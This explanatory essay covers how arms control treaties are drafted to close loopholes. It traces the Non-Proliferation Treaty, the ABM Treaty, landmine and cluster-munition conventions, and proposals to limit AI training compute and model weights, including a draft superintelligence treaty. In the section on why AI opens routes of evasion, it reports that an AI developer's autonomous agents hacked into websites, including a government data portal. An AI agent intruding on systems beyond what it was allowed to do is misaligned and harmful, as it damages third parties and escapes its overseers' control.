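# Drafting arms control agreements to close loopholes, from nuclear weapons to AI training compute and model weights

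## Whom an arms control treaty binds and how loopholes arise

In an arms control treaty, states promise one another to limit or give up certain weapons, or the means of making them. The best known is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them. A government can defeat such a treaty by breaking its promise, or by keeping to the exact wording while a company, a neighbour outside the treaty or a slightly different machine does what the negotiators hoped to stop. A gap that allows the second is called a loophole, and closing it is largely a matter of drafting. Proposals to limit the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made this old problem relevant again.

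Diplomats took up the problem of loopholes in 1965, three years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. On 19 November that year, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2028 (XX), which asked the disarmament conference in Geneva to negotiate a treaty based on five principles (*Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, UN General Assembly, 1966). The first was that the treaty should be "void of any loop-holes" that might let nuclear or non-nuclear powers spread nuclear weapons, "directly or indirectly", "in any form".

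A treaty that banned only the handover of a finished bomb would not meet the Assembly's formula, because "in any form" covers more than outright gifts and "indirectly" covers transfers through middlemen. The formula names both nuclear and non-nuclear powers, so the treaty also had to restrain the giver as well as the receiver. But "powers" means states, so the formula leaves out companies and individuals, and it does not address what a state may do before the treaty takes effect or after the state withdraws.

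In a later debate of the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, a delegate remarked that every member state agreed with the principle "in theory", according to the United Nations summary record. While the resolution was still a draft, another speaker had asked whether its principles were a moral exhortation or a list of prerequisites for a treaty. Legally, they were an exhortation, because a General Assembly resolution of this sort is a recommendation, and its principles could bind governments only through the words of a treaty. According to the United Nations record of the earlier meeting, the same speaker accepted that two states might inspect each other as effectively as an international agency could, provided that their agreement had no loopholes and that the inspectors commanded universal respect. A gap in verification can still ruin a ban whose wording has no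 loopholes.

### Parties, outsiders and private companies

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the rules for those words. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. A government that promises to stop its companies from doing something therefore cannot later claim, as an excuse, that its laws gave it no power to stop them.

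Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty generally doesn't bind states outside it. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons never applied to them. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. American officials still treat much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them as law. Much the same rules would apply to an agreement between the United States and China.

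Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes, and interpreters also consider the parties' later agreements and consistent practice. Under Article 32, they can use the negotiating record to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning where the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

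Good faith and a treaty's purpose do not close loopholes by themselves. A reader can use the purpose to choose among meanings the words could have, but not to add words that the negotiators left out. Still, lawyers do argue that if a treaty exists to stop the spread of a weapon, whatever spreads the weapon breaks the treaty, and they sometimes win.

The International Court of Justice drew that line in 1950. The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent disputes to commissions of three: one member from each side, and a third whom the UN Secretary-General could appoint if the two sides failed to agree. The three governments, accused of violating human rights, refused to name their members. The Court advised that they had a duty to do so. But it also advised that the treaties did not let the Secretary-General appoint the third member until both sides had named theirs, and that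 its task was to interpret the treaties, not revise them. The commissions never sat. One sentence in the treaties on what happens when a party refuses to appoint a member would have prevented this. The dispute did at least reach a court, which few arms control disputes do.

Companies raise a separate difficulty. A treaty promise is the promise of a state, and international law does not normally treat private conduct as the state's own act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out when it does in its 2001 articles on state responsibility:

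- Article 4 covers the organs of the state, such as a ministry or an army.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, for instance a private firm that runs a prison.
- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that the state afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

These tests are hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because the evidence did not show effective American control of the operations in question. A state's ownership of a company is also not enough to make the company's acts those of the state, according to the Commission's commentary.

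A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the Court attributed the occupation to Iran only from the point when Iran's leaders endorsed it. But it held Iran responsible for the opening phase too, because Iran already had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing. A drafter can use this rule by writing a duty to prevent into the treaty. A government then breaches the treaty if it stands idle, and nobody has to prove who directed the company. The Security Council imposed duties of this kind in resolution 1540 of 2004, on weapons of mass destruction.

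### Loopholes, violations and deliberate ambiguity

American export controls on AI chips are domestic law, not a treaty, but they show the difference between a violation and a loophole. Washington has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, and smuggling them violates those controls. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a congressional hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports. Renting was a loophole, because a Chinese company that rents time on the same chip in a third country's data centre imports nothing, and for years the rules largely did not cover such rentals. The Commerce Department moved to restrict them on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions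 should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government needs inspectors and penalties to stop smuggling, but it needed a new rule to restrict rentals.

Deliberate ambiguity differs from other loopholes because all the negotiators know about it. They leave a word vague when a precise one would keep a state from signing. In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties undertake to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, with no deadline and no list of measures. Several non-nuclear states wanted more, but the United States and the Soviet Union refused. A vague clause may be worth accepting to get a treaty, but it is a poor way to word the central ban, because each side will interpret it differently.

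### Four routes of evasion

A party can evade an arms control treaty by shifting restricted activity to an actor, item, place or time that the treaty does not cover. Each of these four routes relies on a rule that applies unless the drafters override it.

| Route | What applies if the text is silent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another actor | A state answers for its own organs and agents, and a non-party owes nothing | Private suppliers in the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge parts to Libya |
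| Another item | Words keep their ordinary meaning (Article 31) | The Treaty of Versailles limited German guns but not long-range rockets, which the German army took up around 1930 |
| Another place | The treaty covers each party's territory (Article 29); duties over companies abroad need express words | German shipyards, unable to build submarines at home, designed them in the 1920s through an office in the Netherlands |
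| Another time | Earlier acts stay outside the treaty (Article 28), and a state that lawfully withdraws is free of it | North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006 |

Real cases combine these routes. The Dutch submarine office moved the work to another place and, because it was a separate company, to another actor. One transaction can also be a violation by one state and a loophole for another. Libya, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, broke it by pursuing a bomb, while a country whose workshops machined the parts may not have broken any clause.

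### Why AI opens all four

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on huge quantities of text, images or other data, measure its errors and adjust the weights. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand such chips, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, do about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. One thousand chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days, so a limit on the number of chips does not by itself limit training compute.

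Development continues after the first large training run. Post-training is further training that improves a model or adapts it to particular tasks. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it part of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. All three affect which items a treaty should limit. A treaty that limits only "large training runs" would leave a developer free to take a permitted model and raise its ability by post-training or distillation.

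Unlike nuclear weapons, which came from government programmes, the leading AI models are built by private companies, and they increasingly act on their own. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Nothing public suggests that the US government directed or adopted those intrusions, so under the Commission's tests they were not acts of the United States. A treaty in which governments promised only to refrain from such acts themselves would not have covered them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar incident was not a deliberate attack.

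Regulators can count AI chips because they are physical goods with a concentrated supply. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those. But controls on these chips also give buyers a reason to purchase them through another country or company. A News reports American measures against purchases through the overseas affiliates of Chinese companies, and says that Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre operator, is suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. The supply may also become less concentrated. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design, although The Straits Times quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If they catch up, a treaty that relied on Nvidia's order book would miss a growing share of chips.

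Unlike centrifuges, model weights can be copied like any other computer file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having trained it, and inspectors cannot recall an open-weight release. Timing therefore matters more than it did for nuclear material. A developer that published its weights the day before a treaty took effect would not have violated it.

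### Where diplomacy stands

No binding agreement between states limits the training of frontier AI models or the spread of their weights. The Council of Europe opened an AI convention for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Researchers have published drafts closer to arms control, but no government has signed one. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have a dialogue and the beginnings of a hotline.

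On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan but kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, the two governments held a first AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading, and agreed to hold another by the end of November (Wallstreetcn, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, 2026). After a summit in Washington days later, both sides announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

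ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements that the two governments published. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". These differences matter little in a plan to talk, but in a treaty, two texts that differed would give each side its own version of the agreement. Neither quoted passage defines an "incident", and the investor Stephen Wu wondered in The Straits Times whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

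Trump and Xi Jinping reached a further, still looser understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent described it on television in two ways, saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a decision to strike a single vehicle, but the second probably would not. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi urging that AI remain "under human control" and does not mention military operations. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military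 AI*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would begin.

The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, there was no public report that it had taken place or produced any result. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

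An AI arms control treaty does not look close. China's foreign ministry repeated in 2026 that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*), while Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chips are the most countable thing such a treaty could limit, but countries still set rules on them unilaterally and protest each other's. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry objected to American restrictions on renting computing power abroad, calling them interference in China's normal cooperation with other countries (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*).

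## Define what is controlled

Negotiators have to define a weapon before they can limit it, and a government trying to evade the treaty will usually start with the definition. Most arms control definitions work in one of four ways.

| Definition by | Example | What it misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Biological agents with no peaceful justification (Biological Weapons Convention) | Little on paper, but a holder can claim a peaceful purpose | High, because inspectors must judge what the holder intends |
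| List | The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention | New substances, and substances too common to list | Moderate, through declarations, visits and samples |
| Technical parameter | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty) | Items just outside the number, and the same weapon on a ship or aircraft | Varies with how easily an outsider can measure the parameter |
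| Name | The battleships each navy could keep (Washington Naval Treaty) | Anything built later | Low, at least for something as large as a battleship |

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, as reprinted by the National Academies, bars parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep a small anthrax culture to test a vaccine, but a state could not justify tonnes of it on peaceful grounds. Because the article does not list specific agents, the ban will cover a pathogen created decades from now as soon as it exists. Lawyers call this kind of wording a general purpose criterion.

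The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same technique. Article II treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only while the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The condition on quantity matters because inspectors can measure a stockpile more easily than they can establish intent.

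Defining banned items by their purpose leaves few loopholes, but it does not expose a state that lies. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 convention, which has no inspectorate. The convention's wording is also weaker on equipment, since it bans only what is "designed" to use biological agents for hostile purposes. Switzerland observed that hardly any equipment is specific to such use, and reserved the right to decide what the clause covered. The United States objected and offered a test based on what an item's design indicates. Few items would meet that test, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

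The chemical negotiators made their purpose definition workable by adding lists. The three schedules determine which chemicals companies must declare and which plants inspectors visit. The negotiators stated in the annex containing the schedules that they do not define chemical weapons. Without that statement, the schedules would have opened a large loophole. Chlorine is not listed because industry uses it so widely, but the Syrian air force's chlorine bombs were chemical weapons. So were the Novichok nerve agents before the parties added them to the schedules in 2019.

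Someone has to measure a numerical limit, even though it looks more objective than a limit based on purpose. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 named the existing missiles that each side had to destroy and used range to determine which future missiles it covered. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, even if no test had shown it flying that far. The United States accused Russia of testing the 9M729 cruise missile beyond 500 km, Russia put the missile's maximum range at 480 km, and the treaty ended in 2019 with the dispute unresolved. The treaty also applied only to ground-launched missiles, so the United States destroyed its ground-launched Tomahawks but kept the ones on its ships.

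Listing weapons by name leaves the least room for later argument, but the parties have to bargain over every entry. The original American plan for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 would have scrapped Japan's new battleship *Mutsu*. Japan insisted on keeping it, and in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two. The negotiators could not list ships that had not yet been built, so they limited tonnage and gun calibre instead, and the navies promptly built cruisers up to those limits.

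### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and future technology

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its definition of an ABM system combined a purpose with a list of components. Article II, as published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, defines an ABM system by its purpose, which is to stop long-range missiles or parts of them in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. In 1985, the phrase "currently consisting of" divided the US government.

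The two delegations also initialled a set of agreed statements, collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Statement D deals with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If anyone created them, the parties would have to discuss and agree on any specific limits.

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that included work on shooting down missiles with lasers in space. If "ABM system" meant anything that counters missiles, Article V prohibited the United States from testing such a laser. If it meant the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972, only Statement D applied, which does not mention testing.

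Until October 1985 American officials had told Congress and the allies that Article V covered the new technologies too. This became known as the narrow reading, because it allowed less work under SDI. John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser, defended it in a 1987 conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He argued that the word "currently" showed that Article II applied to future systems, and he recalled that the working group on Article V had agreed that the article covered both current and new technologies. Statement D also has a purpose under the narrow reading, since it sets out how the parties would deal with a new type of system that one of them wanted to deploy at a permitted site.

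McConnell (1987), in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, entered into the Congressional Record a summary of the case for the broad reading by Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The staff argued that if Article II already covered every future system, then Article III already banned their deployment and Statement D was superfluous. They pointed out that Article V bans rapid reloading of launchers, which makes little sense for a laser. They also cited the negotiating record. By their account, the Soviet delegation wanted a definition limited to the three components, and accepted "currently consisting of" only after the Americans assured it that limits on future systems would be settled elsewhere.

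The narrow reading fits the words better, because "currently" would have no function if the list of components were closed. The best evidence for the broad reading concerns what the Soviet Union had agreed to, and the record on that was unclear even to people who had taken part in the negotiations. Paul Nitze, another member of the 1972 delegation, told Rhinelander that the Soviet negotiator had said only that Article V covered "future systems", which could have meant later versions of the old technology.

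The broad reading became public on 6 October 1985, when Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted testing and development of the new technologies and banned only their deployment. McFarlane told Reagan in a memo that week that this reading "came to light" while officials were studying the treaty to find the boundaries of the SDI programme (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1985). Irish, in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, quotes the columnist Anthony Lewis, who thought the reading would embarrass "the most brazen lawyer in town", and a Pentagon official, Philip Kunsberg, who was astonished by the gap between the treaty's text and what people attributed to it. The Soviet government, many European allies and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of 1972, all objected to the reading, according to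 the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*.

Nitze had meanwhile pointed out, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, that if the United States defended its lasers by reading individual sentences in isolation, the Soviet Union could defend its large radar at Krasnoyarsk the same way. Washington was accusing Moscow of violating the treaty with that radar. But another of the agreed statements allowed large radars for tracking objects in space, without qualification, so the accusation depended on reading that exception in the light of the whole treaty.

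Reagan decided that the broader interpretation of the ABM Treaty was "fully justified" but that SDI would stay within the narrow one, according to the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993.

Article II could have defined an ABM system more clearly, as any system to counter strategic missiles in flight, whatever physical principle it uses, and then listed the three components as examples. The biological convention, which opened for signature a few weeks before the ABM Treaty was signed, uses a similar phrase, "whatever their origin or method of production". But Nitze found that the Soviet Union had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems, so the Americans might not have got a treaty if they had insisted on the clearer text. They instead accepted an ambiguous text, which they told Congress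 was clear.

The negotiators did better where they could measure what they were limiting. They barred most phased-array radars with a "potential" above three million, calculated by multiplying average power in watts by antenna area in square metres. In 1987 Nitze was discussing similar thresholds for lasers and particle beams with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how, a decade later, American and Russian negotiators used speed to separate defences against shorter-range missiles from ABM systems. The agreements exempted interceptors slower than 3 km a second from the treaty if they were not tested against long-range targets, and left each country to judge for itself whether faster ones complied. The agreements never entered into force.

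### Landmines, cluster munitions and the wording of exemptions

A single adverb in a definition can create as serious a loophole as an undefined technology. A 1996 protocol on landmines, reproduced by the National Security Archive, covered mines "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A footnote to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) explains that the Red Cross feared a government would use the word "primarily" to claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other main purpose.

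The governments that wanted "primarily" were concerned more narrowly with anti-vehicle mines that armies fit with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to remove it. In its declaration on the protocol (in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank), Austria explained that the word was meant to keep such mines out of the definition. Germany and more than 20 other delegations made a similar statement.

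The drafters of the 1997 Ottawa Convention replaced "primarily" with an explicit exemption, under which a mine meant for vehicles does not count as an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. This was an improvement because only anti-vehicle mines can use the exemption, whereas any mine might have a second purpose. Maslen and Herby (1998), who attended the negotiations for the Red Cross, report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that delegates also refused an American request to exempt anti-personnel mines in mixed systems, which scatter them alongside anti-tank mines. The exemption for anti-handling devices does not cover those mines, since such a device must be part of the protected mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it.

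The remaining problem was that if a mine explodes when a passer-by brushes against it, its maker can still call the trigger an anti-handling device. The conference adopted a British proposal to limit such devices to those that react when someone tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb[s]" it. Several states took this to mean that a mine that explodes when someone touches it by accident is an anti-personnel mine. But the convention sets no minimum pressure for a fuse, and governments still disagree about anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off by accident. Some classify these mines by what they can do, and others by what they were designed to do. Canadian law covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, so it at least applies to a soldier who modifies one.

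The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 exempts some weapons by numbers instead. A cluster munition scatters small explosive charges over an area, and many of them fail to explode until a civilian finds them. The convention leaves out a munition that has all of these features:

- fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each submunition;
- a design by which each submunition detects and engages a single target;
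- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each;
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each.

A munition must have all of the listed features to qualify, so a manufacturer cannot offset forty submunitions with excellent electronics, and an inspector who finds one feature missing need not argue about the rest. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two sensor-guided submunitions, qualifies. The weakness of this test is that it uses features as a proxy for harm. The convention sets no maximum failure rate, so a shell with nine heavy submunitions and unreliable electronics could pass on paper and still leave unexploded charges in a field.

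### Defining AI without freezing it

A treaty that limited "large language models" would repeat the mistake of the ABM Treaty's list. A developer could train a system on video or robot movements and deny that it was a language model. A ban tied to gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights, would reward anyone who made another method work. Developers could also fall outside either rule without intending to evade it, because their methods change as research advances.

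The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty that tries to avoid this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions". They adapted this definition from an American whistleblower bill and admit that it is "possibly too broad", since it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards a new approach outside the definition.

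They define superintelligence by ability, as an AI so far beyond humans in cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This states their fear clearly, but it is almost useless as a test for inspectors, because nobody can run it safely and the result depends partly on humanity's defences. It also comes too late, since it can only be applied to a system that has already been trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the finished system, but concede that nobody can confidently predict those beforehand. The meaning of "superintelligence" is also unsettled, since the White House uses the word more loosely.

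The draft sets its limits by the amount of compute used in training. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list. A new technique is therefore forbidden in these runs until someone approves it, whereas a treaty that lists what it forbids leaves a new invention legal until the parties add it. The drawbacks are that inspectors have to read the training code and even harmless improvements have to wait for approval.

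Two of the draft's other definitions are weaker. It defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", bringing back the adverb that the Ottawa negotiators removed. This matters less because hardware built for other uses may also count if it "can be effectively repurposed", and because the draft's monitoring duties depend on total computing capacity. The definition of a training run has a more serious problem. It covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", but it describes parameters as features of a neural network. A system built on some other principle could therefore be an AI under the draft without ever undergoing a "training run". The general promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means" would still apply to it, but the FLOP limits arguably would not.

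### Presuming a forbidden aim

Inspectors can count FLOP more easily than they can prove an aim, so under the MIRI draft, AI development that lacks explicit authorisation and violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The version on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It has the same clause but names a different authorising agency. A government whose laboratory exceeds the limits without authorisation therefore can't argue that the laboratory was only building something else, such as a better translation system. This resembles the general purpose criterion, under which a state that holds an implausibly large quantity of a toxin will struggle to claim that it is for medical research.

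The presumption seems reasonable for very large secret projects, but for smaller ones it would cover a lot of innocent work. According to the draft, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and hardly any of their developers could have been close to superintelligence. At the speed the draft assumes, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the limit in about twelve days. A weather agency that used that much compute on a forecasting model without asking would rightly be considered in breach of the treaty, but the treaty would also presume that it was trying to build something capable of destroying humanity. The same would apply to a company that planned to stop just below the limit and miscounted.

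The draft partly guards against this. Work below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs no approval, so the very broad definition of AI does not prohibit spellcheckers. The treaty's technical body can also authorise exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other safe uses. But these exceptions help only developers that apply in advance, and the clause gives no way to rebut the presumption afterwards. It is also unclear whether an unreported run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP violates a "limit" or only a duty to report. This matters because the draft allows parties to take "Protective Actions" against superintelligence projects, which may include disabling another country's chips.

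MIRI justifies such severity by arguing that one superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so governments cannot wait for proof. Anyone who accepts that argument will tolerate many false accusations. But a false accusation between nuclear powers is also dangerous, and a government that expects to be falsely accused may be slower to report a mistake by one of its own laboratories.

A narrower clause could keep most of the benefit. An unauthorised run above the limit would always be a breach, but the party could avoid the presumption of a forbidden aim by stopping the run, reporting it within a fixed number of days, sealing the weights and giving inspectors the code and data. Inspectors can check each of those steps without deciding what anyone intended. Because a developer might still exceed the limit on purpose and then confess, the clause should not let it keep the model.

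## Write the ban on transfer and assistance

A ban on making a weapon achieves little if a state that has the weapon can hand it over or teach others to build it. Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibit both. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article II, every other party promises not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

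The bargain goes back to an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1961. It called for an agreement in which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons to non-nuclear states or pass on the information needed to make them. Non-nuclear states would promise not to make such weapons or "otherwise acquire control" of them. The resolution did not define control, so it was unclear whether the United States had given up control of an American bomb kept on a West German airfield behind an American lock. The two superpowers spent most of the next six years trying to resolve that question.

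### The drafts of 1965 and the Multilateral Force

In December 1960 the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that would belong to NATO as a whole. According to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, NATO would receive five American submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles, but the US president would keep sole control of firing through coded switches. The United States hoped that sharing the force would discourage its allies from building their own bombs. West Germany was the keenest, and its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, called nuclear weapons the "decisive criterion of sovereignty". The Soviet Union objected that German sailors would gain access to the missiles.

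Shaker (1980), who served in Egypt's delegation to the talks, compares the drafts that followed in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The American draft of August 1965 would have allowed the force. It barred transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, and any step that would increase the number of states and organisations with "independent power" to use nuclear weapons. As long as the United States could veto a launch, the force would have had no independent power, so creating it would not have increased that number.

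Besides the Multilateral Force, this way of counting would have allowed a nuclear state to give all its weapons to a European organisation and surrender its veto, because the organisation would have replaced the state as a nuclear power and the total would not have changed. The United States thought this unlikely, but Britain wanted it ruled out. Egypt's delegate asked what would happen if the organisation later dissolved, since its members might divide the weapons among themselves.

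The Soviet draft of September 1965 was much stricter. It would have barred nuclear states from giving others any part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons, from handing weapons to foreign troops under an alliance's command, and from passing on information about their use. NATO would have had to stop training allied crews, and American officials feared the treaty would also prevent them from discussing nuclear strategy with their allies. George Ball, a senior State Department official, said the United States would not invite the Soviet Union to sit at the NATO table.

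In March 1966 the Americans defined control as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision of a nuclear-weapon state. The Soviet delegate asked what would happen if the allies rejected that state's veto at a critical moment, if they found a way to open the locks on the weapons, or if NATO dissolved. The Americans pointed out that their definition covered ability as well as right, so an ally that could open the locks would already have control. This answered the question about the locks, but not the wider Soviet objection that more than a hundred countries would be relying on one country's veto.

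The deadlock ended in the autumn of 1966, when Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko met Secretary of State Dean Rusk in New York and then visited Washington. The United States dropped the multilateral option, and the Soviet Union stopped insisting that NATO end its existing arrangements. On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts in Geneva. Articles I and II did not change again before the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

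### What each phrase blocks

The negotiators settled the Multilateral Force problem mainly by deleting qualifiers. Once they had removed "national control", nobody needed to decide whether an alliance counted as a state. Article I bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes companies, individuals and international bodies. That is far wider than the American law of 1946, which, as Selezneva points out, banned transfers "to another country". Under the American reading of Article I, even a UN peacekeeping force could not receive nuclear weapons. The phrase also stops one nuclear-weapon state from giving a bomb to another, which neither of the 1965 drafts did. But it covers only who receives the weapon, and Article I does not require a government to stop a private company from selling one.

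The ban applies only to bombs and warheads. Rusk told the Senate that the treaty did not deal with missiles or other delivery vehicles. The United States could therefore continue to supply Britain with Polaris missiles, for which the British made their own warheads.

"Directly, or indirectly" had a narrower meaning in the early drafts. The American draft referred to transfers through a military alliance, and the Soviet one to transfers through third states or groups of states. The final text does not define "indirectly". Switzerland took it to cover supplies sent through any third state, whether or not that state had joined the treaty. The American arms control director, Gerard Smith, gave the Senate a similar explanation in 1969. Some people in the American debate worried that Moscow would later claim that taking part in NATO's nuclear planning was an indirect transfer.

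Egypt proposed adding "in any form whatsoever" so that the ban would clearly cover gifts, sales, partial ownership and temporary loans. It had also warned about transfers that result from negligence. The superpowers replied that the article had no loopholes. They were probably right about gifts and loans, but it is not clear that a government "transfers" a warhead when poor security allows someone to steal it.

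The words "control over" bar a state from keeping a weapon in name while giving someone else the power to fire it. Shaker adopts the lawyer Eric Stein's definition, under which a nuclear-weapon state may not give up custody, allow so much access that someone could take the weapon away, or surrender the final decision to fire. A host country that can forbid a launch from its soil does not have control in this sense, because it can only prevent the weapon's use.

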